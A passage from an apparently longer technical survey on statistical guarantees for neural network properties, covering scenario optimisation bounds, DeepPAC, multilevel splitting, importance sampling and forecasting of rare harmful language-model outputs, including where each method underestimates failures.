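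For example, suppose researchers fit a 768-dimensional box to 9,900 activations, using axes they chose beforehand. The original theorem gives $V \le 16.1\%$ at 95% confidence. If a few outliers determine most of the box's sides and there are only 300 support samples, the wait-and-judge limit is about 3.6%.

When the count is close to $d$, the wait-and-judge limit can be worse than the original theorem's. For example, a disk has three variables, but two points sometimes determine the smallest disk around 1,650 points. At 99.999% confidence, the wait-and-judge limit is then about 1.2%, while the original theorem gives 1%.

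Nobody knows the number of support samples in advance, so it is harder to plan how many samples to draw. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) starts with a guess at that number, draws as many samples as the guess requires, and counts the support samples. If there are too many, it raises the guess and draws again. For convex problems, *Scen-Opt* (2026) provides software that counts the support samples and computes the risk bound.

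### What the count cannot tell us

Garatti and Campi (2023) prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that the data alone cannot give a useful probabilistic limit on $V$ given the number of support samples. The 3.6% limit therefore does not mean that, given that we counted 300 support samples, $V$ for this box is below 3.6% with 95% probability.

In the counterexample, the problem is to find the lowest point in the plane that satisfies every sampled constraint. Each constraint requires the point to lie inside a shape open at the top, which is a U with probability $q$ and a V otherwise. The U shapes have their lowest points on a vertical line, and the V shapes have theirs on a horizontal line above all of the U shapes. There is exactly one support sample only if at most one of the $N$ samples is a V. The solution then violates essentially all other Vs, so its violation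 probability is at least $1-q$.

With $q = 0.1$ and 20 samples, a count of one therefore guarantees that $V$ is at least 90%. The small count, which would normally suggest a low risk, here means that the sample was extremely unrepresentative. The wait-and-judge bound still holds because the probability of such a sample is about two in a billion billion. The bound limits the joint probability of a small count and a high risk, not the probability of a high risk given a small count.

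Garatti and Campi show that researchers can make conditional statements if they add a prior, which is an assumption about how likely different counts are before seeing the data. A mild prior is enough for strong conclusions that don't depend much on its details. People want the conditional statement for a single box that a company is about to deploy, so the certificate should include the prior.

### When the problem isn't convex

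Most problems that involve the inner layers of a neural network aren't convex, so the number of variables no longer limits the number of support samples. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of support samples can grow without bound.

Wait-and-judge bounds can still apply. Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, list three conditions on the fitting procedure, none of which involves convexity:

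- The order of the samples makes no difference.
- Adding samples that the solution already satisfies leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a sample that the solution violates changes it.

The smallest box on fixed axes meets all three conditions, but a box whose axes are fitted to the samples fails the second, because refitting with a new activation from inside the box can rotate the axes.

Counting the support samples is the harder part. In convex problems, they are usually those that touch the edge of the fitted region. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that in non-convex problems, samples away from the edge may also be needed to reproduce the solution. According to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025), the time to find the exact count typically grows exponentially with $N$.

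As a shortcut, Garatti and Campi, in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, suggest removing the samples one at a time, solving the problem again each time, and putting a sample back only if its removal changed the solution. The remaining samples may outnumber the smallest set that reproduces the solution, but this only makes the bound more cautious. Their method also lets a fit leave some samples outside the region to achieve a lower objective value. Every sample left outside counts towards $k$, along with those needed to reproduce the solution. They warn against using the share of samples left outside as an estimate of $V$, because the fitting procedure selects solutions for which that share is low.

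*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) gives bounds that use the margin by which samples satisfy their constraints and don't explicitly depend on the number of variables. The bounds hold for every candidate solution at once, so they still apply if the optimiser doesn't reach the true minimum. But the basic version includes the term $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2N}$, and making that term smaller than 1% at 95% confidence takes 14,979 samples. Another term measures how flexible the whole family of constraint functions is, and it would be hard to find a useful value for the later layers of a language model.

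### Fitting a linear model to a network's scores

DeepPAC, a tool for testing image classifiers, fits a simple model of the score instead of a region. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, start with an image and allow every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount, which gives a box. They draw random points from the box, compute the score $s$ at each, and fit a linear function $g$ with the smallest possible error $\lambda$:

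$$\min_{g,\,\lambda}\; \lambda \quad \text{subject to } |g(h_i) - s(h_i)| \le \lambda \text{ for every sample } h_i.$$

The variables are the coefficients of $g$ and the error $\lambda$, so this is a convex scenario program even though the network is not convex. With enough samples, the network's score stays within $\lambda$ of the linear model $g$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the box. The tool then finds the corner where $g$ is highest. If $g + \lambda$ is negative there, it is negative throughout the box, so $V \le \varepsilon$.

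In a small example with two inputs, the linear model has three coefficients, so with $\lambda$ there are four variables. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 99.9% confidence, Li and colleagues use 2,182 samples, based on the formula

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\Big).$$

Campi and Garatti's theorem would require only about 1,300 samples. Adding the fitted model's error of 9.82 to its peak of −10.51 gives an upper limit of −0.69 on the score, so the box passes.

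Real images have too many variables for this. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, the full program has more than 7,000 variables and 630,000 constraints. It ran out of memory even with a tolerance of 40%. DeepPAC therefore estimates most coefficients roughly, freezes them, and refines only the important ones. When it combines separately fitted models for several classes, it freezes all the coefficients and refits only $\lambda$ on new samples. That program has one variable, so at the same tolerance and confidence the zero-failure bound would require 688 samples, regardless of how many coefficients were fitted earlier.

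The researchers tested two large ImageNet classifiers, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4 on a scale of 255. With ten classes, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 images for one classifier and 29 for the other. With all 1,000 classes, it certified 10 and 6. Each test used 121,600 samples. Existing formal verification tools couldn't handle networks of this size.

The DeepPAC paper compares its method on smaller networks with PROVERO, which tests the measure claim directly from passes and failures. PROVERO often certified boxes in which pixels could change by more than 100, although an attack had found failures within smaller boxes. The largest change DeepPAC certified was mostly between the largest that a formal verifier could prove safe and the smallest at which the attack succeeded.

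Li and colleagues conclude that their property is stronger than the measure claim. It implies the measure claim, and not the other way round, but it still allows failures on a share $\varepsilon$ of the box. Without any linear model, 688 clean draws would establish $V \le 1\%$. The model helps by making the test harder to pass. It extends the trend in the scores to the worst corner, where random draws almost never land, and the box gets no certificate if the extended trend predicts a failure there.

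The worst corner can also expose a real failure. In a test of Baidu's image recognition service, DeepPAC did not certify a picture of a dandelion. When the researchers submitted the image at the model's worst corner, the service's top label changed from "dandelion" to "sky".

Other researchers have since used the same approach. *TrajPAC* (2023) applies DeepPAC's method to networks that predict where pedestrians will walk. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains a controller and its safety certificate by any method, then sets some of the certificate's parameters with a scenario program so that the guarantee covers them. *From Global to Local* (2026) uses the formula above to verify learned predictions of which states a system can reach. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that a substantial body of work on verification from data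 relies on the scenario approach.

The method would also work for a score over a box of activations. In 4,096 dimensions, the linear model and its error have 4,098 variables, so fitting them all at once would take about 430,000 samples for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 99.9% confidence. With the coefficients frozen first, the guarantee would again need only 688 new samples, in addition to however many it takes to find a good model.

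### Freezing the region and testing it

A simpler remedy is to freeze the fitted region and test it on fresh samples. The zero-failure and Clopper-Pearson bounds then apply because the region is fixed before the test begins. They hold regardless of how many variables the region has, whether the fitting problem was convex, or whether the optimiser found the true minimum.

Samples held out for testing can't also improve the fit. Suppose researchers have 1,000 points and want to fit the narrowest strip around them. If they use all 1,000 for the fit, the scenario theorem gives $V \le 0.63\%$ at 95% confidence. If they fit the strip to 701 points and keep 299 for a zero-failure test, a pass shows only that $V \le 1\%$, and the strip has only a 34% chance of passing. With few variables, it is better to use every sample for the fit.

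With thousands of variables, it is better to freeze the region before testing it on held-out samples. From Kezins and colleagues' 100 held-out activations, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 24% of similar activations fall outside the GPT-2 box and at most about 84% fall outside the Llama box. These limits hold even though the axes were fitted to data, because the test activations were held out. The limits are high because the boxes miss many activations, and a larger test would only measure the miss rate more precisely.

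Researchers could improve coverage by combining the two remedies, keeping the shape of the fitted box and enlarging it around its centre until it contains all 299 new activations. Because only one variable, the scale, depends on the new samples, the enlarged box contains at least 99% of similar activations with 95% confidence. However, a larger box is harder to certify for the classifier. The original boxes already contained points that the classifiers would let through, and enlarging them keeps those points and may add more.

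*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the number of support samples with the results on fresh samples to bound the risk. Its bounds are never higher than the wait-and-judge bounds. In a case study on aircraft control, they gave better estimates of the risk than either kind of evidence alone.

Freezing is the only practical choice for the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues trained. A five-dimensional cone in their smallest model has five basis vectors of 1,536 coordinates each. Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular and have length 1 leaves 7,665 free variables. Even if the scenario theorem applied, certifying $V \le 1\%$ at 95% confidence would take roughly 780,000 sampled directions, each with its own text to generate and judge.

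The theorem doesn't apply, because a direction's effect on refusal isn't a convex function of the basis vectors. Wait-and-judge bounds don't help either. Gradient training moves the basis slightly in response to almost every sample, including directions that already work. This violates the second of Garatti and colleagues' conditions, and nearly every training sample would count as a support sample.

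Once the cone is frozen, 299 fresh directions are enough if they all meet a pass mark set in advance. Fresh directions only guard against overfitting to directions, and the cone could also overfit to the training prompts, so the test prompts must be new too, as they were in the original study.

If the cone fails and the researchers train it further, the next test needs new directions and the usual correction for repeated attempts.

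## How can failures too rare for plain sampling be measured?

Plain sampling estimates the violation probability $V$ as the share of random draws that fail. With $N$ independent draws, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by $V$) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-V}{NV}}.$$

A relative error of 10% therefore takes about $100/V$ draws. If $V = 10^{-12}$, that is $10^{14}$ draws, and the first failure takes a trillion draws on average to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that very rare failures can still matter. If a model answers a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day.

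Rare-event methods need far fewer draws than plain sampling because they either steer the draws towards failures or extrapolate from points that pass. But they can all greatly underestimate the probability of failure, often with no warning sign.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Adaptive multilevel splitting writes $V$ as a product of larger probabilities. Take a series of rising score levels, $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$. Any point that violates the property has a score above all the earlier levels too, so

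$$V = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s(h) \ge L_k \;\big|\; s(h) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes, so that each factor is about one tenth:

1. Draw $N$ points from $\mu$ and compute their scores.
2. Rank the points by score, and set the next level at the lowest score in the top tenth.
3. Keep the top tenth, discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ points again.
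4. Move each copy by a Markov chain, which is a series of small random steps, without letting it fall below the level.
5. Go back to the ranking step, and stop when the level reaches zero. Multiply the shares of points that reached each level.

The moves in step 4 follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule. When $\mu$ is uniform, a point takes a proposed step if that keeps it inside $R$ and at or above the current level, and otherwise stays where it is. For other distributions, it also rejects some steps to less likely places. After enough steps, the copies are spread out like fresh draws from the part of $\mu$ above the level and can be used to estimate the next factor.

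If $V = 10^{-12}$, there are twelve levels. With 10,000 independent points at each level, the relative error of each factor is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1 \times 10{,}000)} = 3\%$. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the relative error of the product is $\sqrt{12} \times 3\% \approx 10\%$. The twelve levels take 120,000 points in total, while plain sampling would need $10^{14}$ for the same relative error.

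The moves add computation, because every step requires a new score. With 1,000 steps per point between levels, the run needs about 110 million scores, still nearly a million times fewer than plain sampling. This is practical for a small classifier that takes an activation as input. If each score required a second of text generation, the run would take three and a half years.

The 10% error is also a best case, because copies of the same survivor tend to resemble each other and errors can carry over between levels. If the errors at all twelve levels were perfectly correlated, they would add up to 36%.

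Splitting can find failures that plain sampling would almost never find. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional ball, the property failed everywhere within 99% of the radius, but a uniform draw had only about one chance in $10^{18}$ of landing there. Suppose that the score rises steadily towards the centre. The top tenth of the first points then lie within 99.944% of the radius, and the top tenth at the next level lie within 99.888%. After 18 levels, the points reach the failing region.

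### Splitting on neural networks

Multilevel splitting dates from work on particle transmission in 1951. Structural reliability engineers use a version called subset simulation. The tutorial *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates it by estimating the probability that two standard normal variables add up to more than 9. The exact value is known, about one in ten billion, so readers can check the estimate.

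Webb and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks and tested it on a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for this network, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. With 10,000 points per level and 1,000 moves per point, splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed eight. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328 properties. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

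When splitting returns a number above zero, it has found at least one failing point, which refutes the claim that the property holds throughout the region. When there are no failures, the basic algorithm never stops, because it keeps finding slightly higher levels below zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped the run and returned zero once the running product fell below a chosen threshold, $P_{\min}$. In one experiment the threshold was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Stopping this way guarantees that the finished estimate would have been smaller than $P_{\min}$, but $V$ itself could be larger, since the run may have missed some failures.

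They also tested image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, and the results agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two methods. Inputs with more dimensions required more moves. For handwritten digits, 250 moves per point gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, but small colour images needed more. Those images have 3,072 dimensions, not far from the 4,096 coordinates of an activation in a mid-sized language model.

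An estimate of $V$ can reveal changes in robustness that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier while training it to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. After about 20 rounds, its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall.

They warn that their method may be the wrong one if there is an effective adversary. The distance to the nearest failing point may then matter more than how common failures are, and the failing points may have a total probability below $P_{\min}$, or even zero.

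The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that splitting could also be adapted to language models, but notes that it would still have to find actual failures. Angell and colleagues describe a related study in which Dorman and others used Markov chains to sample rare outputs from a model trained on children's stories. The experiments measured readability, not safety.

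### When splitting climbs the wrong hill

Splitting assumes that the points with the highest scores now are the best places to look for failures later. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructs examples where this is false.

In one of them, a point has two coordinates, $u_1$ and $u_2$, drawn from independent standard normal distributions. The property fails if $u_1 > 4$ or $u_2 > 5$. The first pocket of failures has probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the second only $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, so nearly all of $V$ comes from the first. But the score rises slowly with $u_1$ until $u_1 = 3.5$ and quickly after that. With $u_2$, it rises quickly until $u_2 = 2$ and then slowly, so near the starting point the score increases faster toward the second pocket, even though that pocket contributes far less to $V$.

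After two levels, the remaining points have either $u_2$ above about 2.3 or $u_1$ above about 3.7, and only about 1% of the probability is on the $u_1$ side. Breitung used 500 points per level, of which 50 survive each cut, so on average only 0.5 of the survivors are on the $u_1$ side. If none are, the points move the wrong way, towards $u_2 = 5$, and the run returns an estimate of about a hundredth of $V$. With 10,000 points per level, about ten survivors would be on the $u_1$ side. Breitung accepts that more samples can solve each of these problems, but objects that users can't tell from the output when they need more.

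Other methods can fail in the same way. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tested a different algorithm on a function that Breitung had designed to defeat subset simulation, and most runs initially overestimated the system's reliability.

The estimate can also depend on how we write the score, even if the set of failing points stays the same. Breitung reports that replacing a straight-line score with an S-shaped one lowered an estimate from the correct $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. The S-shaped formula as printed would move the points in the right direction, but a curve a hundred times taller would cause this error in almost every run. For a harm classifier, probabilities and logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) rank points identically, so we can use either. The choice matters when we combine several scores, for example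 by taking the highest, because rescaling one of them changes which points survive.

In another example, failures occurred in four equally likely pockets, and only nine of 50 runs found all four. Breitung warns that missing pockets may lead to underestimates. Here, though, losing a pocket need not affect the estimate, because the pockets are mirror images and points pass each level at the same rate in all of them. The run would still not show where all the failures are.

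In theory, splitting is unbiased if the moves produce perfect samples at every level and the scores have a continuous distribution. Unbiasedness means only that the average over many runs is correct. If most runs return a hundredth of $V$, a few must return much more than $V$ to balance them. Breitung ran a standard example 500 times and found the estimates heavily skewed, so an interval based on their mean and standard deviation would be misleading. The logarithms of the estimates were close to normal, so it makes more sense to compute an interval from those.

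A flat score causes a different problem. If the score in the ball example were only pass or fail, all the first points would tie, and splitting could not select the ones closer to the centre. Scores on activations may be nearly as flat between the sharp boundaries described earlier.

The Markov chain can also mix too slowly, so that the copies stay close to the survivors they came from. A few points that happened to survive then represent the whole region above the level. Webb and colleagues saw larger errors when they kept half of the points at each level instead of a tenth, and the number of moves then mattered much more. Repeating a run with more moves can reveal slow mixing, but even if the two runs agree, both may have missed the same small part of the region.

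### Drawing from a distribution where failures are common

Importance sampling draws points from a different distribution, $q$, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change with weights. Writing $\mu(h)$ and $q(h)$ for the two densities, we can multiply and divide by $q$:

$$V = \int_R \mathbf{1}[s(h) \ge 0]\,\mu(h)\,dh = \int_R \mathbf{1}[s(h) \ge 0]\,\frac{\mu(h)}{q(h)}\,q(h)\,dh.$$

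The last integral is an average over draws from $q$, so we can estimate it by

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(h_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s(h_i) \ge 0], \qquad w(h) = \frac{\mu(h)}{q(h)}.$$

This is unbiased as long as $q$ can produce every failing point that $\mu$ can. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w(h)\,\mathbf{1}[s(h)\ge 0]\big] - V^2\Big),$$

which is small if failing points have small weights. The ideal $q$ is $\mu$ restricted to the failing points. Every draw would then fail and have a weight of exactly $V$, so the variance would be zero. We can't use this $q$ without already knowing $V$, but we can try to get close to it.

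In the square from the first section, the property failed on 0.1% of the area, but on about 5% of draws when half of them came from the 0.1-by-0.1 square in the failing corner. If we use that mixture as $q$, each failure has a weight of 1/50.5, which brings the estimate back to 0.001. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 1,900 draws, compared with 99,900 for plain sampling.

### Rare outputs from a language model

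Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a fixed request. They drew responses from a modified version of the model that gives harmful ones more often. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Both probabilities are easy to compute because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They also mixed some of the original model's probabilities into the sampler so that it could produce every response the original model could.

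The tests covered five models and 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. Overall, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it could estimate probabilities near $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. A failure that rare would appear in only about 5% of plain sampling runs of that size.

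The experiments can't confirm the smallest estimates. A harmful response with a probability of $10^{-4}$ has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 plain samples, and the researchers report some far lower probabilities, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The comparison excludes requests with no harmful plain samples. Another language model classified responses as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes affect both methods.

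Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary rewording raised the estimate from $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$.

These are probabilities over the model's outputs, with the prompt held fixed. To measure $V$ for a region of activation space, we would instead draw activations from $q$ and weight each failing one by $\mu(h)/q(h)$. These weights are easy to compute if $\mu$ is uniform over a ball or a cone. But if $\mu$ is the distribution of activations that real text produces, nobody knows its density. Researchers would have to fit one, and as with Kezins and colleagues' mixture, any errors in the fit would carry over to the estimate.

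High dimensions are another difficulty, and they are why Webb and colleagues preferred splitting. Suppose $\mu$ is a standard normal distribution in each of 4,096 coordinates and $q$ is 10% wider in each. The average squared weight is then about $10^{27}$, so a few enormous weights dominate the estimate. Shifting $q$ along a single direction avoids this, because the weights then depend only on the position along that direction. But we would need to know which direction leads to the failures.

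### A missing pocket can leave no trace

If samples from $q$ rarely land in one of the failure regions, importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a standard normal variable that fails when it is far enough from zero in either direction, with $q$ centred on the edge of one of the two failure regions.

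For example, suppose that the property fails above 4 or below −3, so $V$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$. If $q$ is a normal distribution centred at 4, then 10,000 draws will give an estimate near $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, with an apparent relative error of about 2%. The estimate is too low by a factor of more than 40 because it leaves out everything below −3. A draw from $q$ lands there about once in 780 billion attempts, and its weight would be at least 485 million. The method is unbiased only because of these rare draws, and a run of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none.

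Arief and colleagues saw the same problem in a two-dimensional simulation with two main areas of failure and probabilities as low as $4 \times 10^{-24}$. A simple form of importance sampling found only one of these areas, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although the measured relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that searches the network exhaustively to avoid missing a pocket of failures. It works for piecewise linear networks whose inputs follow a normal distribution. An optimiser finds the most likely failing point, excludes the half-space beyond it, and searches what is left until no failing points remain. The method then builds $q$ from normal distributions centred on the points found. If the first search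 finds nothing, there are no failures and the universal claim is proved. The search uses the same kind of optimisation as some formal verifiers, so it is likely to face similar limits on network size.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Splitting and importance sampling can't give a positive estimate without finding a failure, but some failures may be practically impossible to find. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but we can still estimate the code's probability as $2^{-256}$ if we treat the output as random.

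Wu and Hilton (2024) at ARC develop a method called activation extrapolation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fit a distribution to a model's activations or logits and calculate how much of its probability lies in the failing region. In their experiments, the model fails when it ranks a chosen token as the most probable next token. The failing region is therefore the set of final-layer activations that give that token the highest logit, and its boundaries are flat.

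Their main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records $n$ activations and splits each into a part $a$ along a chosen direction and a remainder $b$, so that the two parts are uncorrelated. It then assumes that the parts are fully independent and combines every $a$ with every $b$ to make $n^2$ synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these in the failing region.

For example, suppose a failure requires an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each of which occurs once in 1,000 activations. If the parts are independent, $V$ is one in a million. A sample of 65,536 activations will probably contain no failures, but it will contain about 65 unusual values of each part. Combining these values gives the right estimate of $V$. But parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. If the unusual values always occurred together, $V$ would be one in 1,000, and any estimate based on independence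 would be 1,000 times too low.

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight artificial distributions of text in which every token was drawn independently. The target tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs of the model. They gave each method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

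Two versions of importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. A simpler form of extrapolation fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. It was barely better than guessing the same well-chosen number for every token. The researchers also used the known probabilities of other tokens to correct each method's estimates, and those probabilities wouldn't be available in a real safety test.

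ARC remains interested in activation extrapolation because developers could train a model to lower the estimate. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which needs examples of failure.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a large deployment. For each prompt they measure $p$, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then assume that for high scores

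$$\ln \Pr(\psi > x) \approx c_1 x + c_0,$$

and fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Under this assumption, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that a test gives the first two rows below, where the factor is two thirds. The other rows follow:

| Prompts | Lowest $p$ in this group | $-\ln p$ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
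| Worst 1% | 0.0001% | 13.8 | Measured |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.01% | 9.2 | Measured |
| Worst 0.01% | 0.2% | 6.1 | Forecast |
| Worst 0.001% | 1.7% | 4.1 | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which the CLEVER score also uses. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line far enough into the tail. They justify this partly by analogy with scaling laws, the regular way in which language models improve with more training. They acknowledge that a test may be too small to reach the tail, and that a fit to ten scores is sensitive to chance.

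The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts designed to elicit dangerous information. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

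The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the prompts always came from the same distribution. If one prompt in 50,000 is an unusual kind that reliably causes a failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none. In that case, the test's ten highest scores will show no sign of the problem. A forecast from the highest scores among sampled activations would have the same limitation.

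Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates, using 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They put 30% of the rewordings in a test set and forecast the worst risks in the rest, with good results. But they appear to have divided the rewordings at random. If so, nearly every request had versions in both sets, and the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for entirely new requests.

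### An estimate is not an upper bound

Suppose a splitting run with 10,000 points per level returns $V \approx 10^{-12}$. Without further assumptions, only the first batch gives an upper limit on $V$, because those points are independent draws from $\mu$. If none of them failed, we can say with 95% confidence that $V$ is at most 0.03%, which is 300 million times the estimate.

Choosing points more cleverly isn't enough to close this gap. Suppose we divide the region into a billion cells of equal probability, and the property fails in just one of them, chosen at random, with scores in the other cells giving no information about which one it is. A run that scores 110 million points can visit at most 11% of the cells, so it has at least an 89% chance of missing the failures. To rule out such a cell, we need to know something about the shape of the failing set.

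Arief and colleagues' 2020 paper and the later *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief and Bai, 2021) use such knowledge to estimate an upper bound on $V$. The 2020 paper assumes that failures are monotone: if a point with non-negative coordinates fails, so does every point at least as large in every coordinate. For example, if $(3, 2)$ passes, every point in the rectangle between the origin and $(3, 2)$ must pass too. The method treats everything outside these rectangles as failing. That set includes every real failure, so its probability is at least $V$.

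The larger set has a known shape, so the researchers can find all of its most likely points and use importance sampling without missing any part of the set. Its jagged outline can require thousands of these points, so the researchers train a small neural network to learn a smoother boundary, then adjust it until the set it classifies as failing again contains everything outside the rectangles. The resulting bound is a random estimate, but with enough samples it is unlikely to fall more than slightly below $V$.

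In the two-dimensional simulation, the upper and lower bounds always contained the true probability, even though the starting samples included failures from only one of the two main failure areas. In a simulation of one car following another, with 15 random inputs, smoothing the boundary reduced the number of points from 5,644 to 42. The researchers calculate that checking whether the crash rate is below $10^{-8}$ would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

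The guarantee holds only if failures are monotone. This assumption is plausible for some physical systems; for example, harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely. It is harder to defend for activations, because a moderate push along a refusal direction might make a model refuse, while a much larger one might produce nonsense. Arief and colleagues suggest learning new coordinates in which failures are monotone, but the guarantee would then depend on having learned them correctly.

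## Why can a region pass random tests and fail at its edges?

A region can fail at its geometric boundary, such as along one edge of a cone, or in the low tail of its scores, where a few percent of points do badly while the median stays high. Random tests are much better at finding failures in the tail. If 3% of a cone's directions fail, 256 uniform draws will contain about eight failures on average, and the main danger is that a summary such as the median hides them. If all the failures lie within a few degrees of one edge, the draws will probably contain none, in which case no summary of the scores can reveal them.

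### How seldom samples reach a cone's edges

Consider a cone with five perpendicular basis vectors, like the largest refusal cones. To find how often a uniform direction lies close to an edge, start with the whole unit sphere in five dimensions. The directions at angle $\varphi$ from a fixed one form a smaller sphere of radius $\sin\varphi$, whose size is proportional to $\sin^3\varphi$. The share of all directions within angle $\theta$ of the fixed one is therefore

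$$C(\theta) = \frac{\int_0^\theta \sin^3\varphi\, d\varphi}{\int_0^\pi \sin^3\varphi\, d\varphi} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{3}{4}\cos\theta + \frac{1}{4}\cos^3\theta.$$

For 10 degrees, $C = 0.0172\%$. Around a basis vector, only 1/16 of these directions are inside the cone, because the other four coefficients must all be non-negative. The cone itself is 1/32 of the sphere, so a uniform direction in the cone has probability $(C/16)/(1/32) = 2C$ of landing within 10 degrees of a given basis vector. The five neighbourhoods don't overlap, which makes the total $10C$, or 0.17%. The probability that 256 draws miss all five is

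$$(1 - 0.00172)^{256} \approx 64\%.$$

The same calculation for smaller cones shows how quickly the edges drop out of the sample:

| Dimensions of the cone | Draws within 10° of some basis vector | Probability that 256 draws all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 4.6% | About 1 in 150,000 |
| 4 | 0.90% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 64% |

In five dimensions, it takes about 13,400 draws to have a 95% chance of landing near every edge at least once.

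Most of the cone's boundary is much easier to reach with random draws. A direction lies within 10 degrees of one of the five largest flat faces if one of its coefficients is below $\sin 10° \approx 0.17$, and about 81% of uniform directions have such a coefficient. Fewer draws land near the smaller faces. Only 0.5% land within 10 degrees of the mixtures of two particular basis vectors, so there is a 26% chance that none of 256 draws will.

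Sharp corners cause the same problem in control engineering, where researchers simulate a system from random starting states to estimate which states it can reach. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) measures a corner by the share of a small ball around its tip that lies inside the region. In the plane, a 15-degree corner fills 1/24 of a small disk, compared with about half for a point on a smooth boundary, so getting a sample equally close to the corner takes about 12 times as many uniform draws. In the paper's experiments, a star with five such corners gave larger errors than a round disk at every sample size.

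A guarantee that the samples miss little of the probability doesn't limit how far the missed part extends. A long, thin spike can contain 0.1% of the probability and still reach far beyond every sample. Limiting that distance requires samples close to every point in the region. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of independent samples needed for this grows exponentially with the dimension in the worst case, whatever method turns the samples into an estimate.

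### Balls and boxes leave different parts untested

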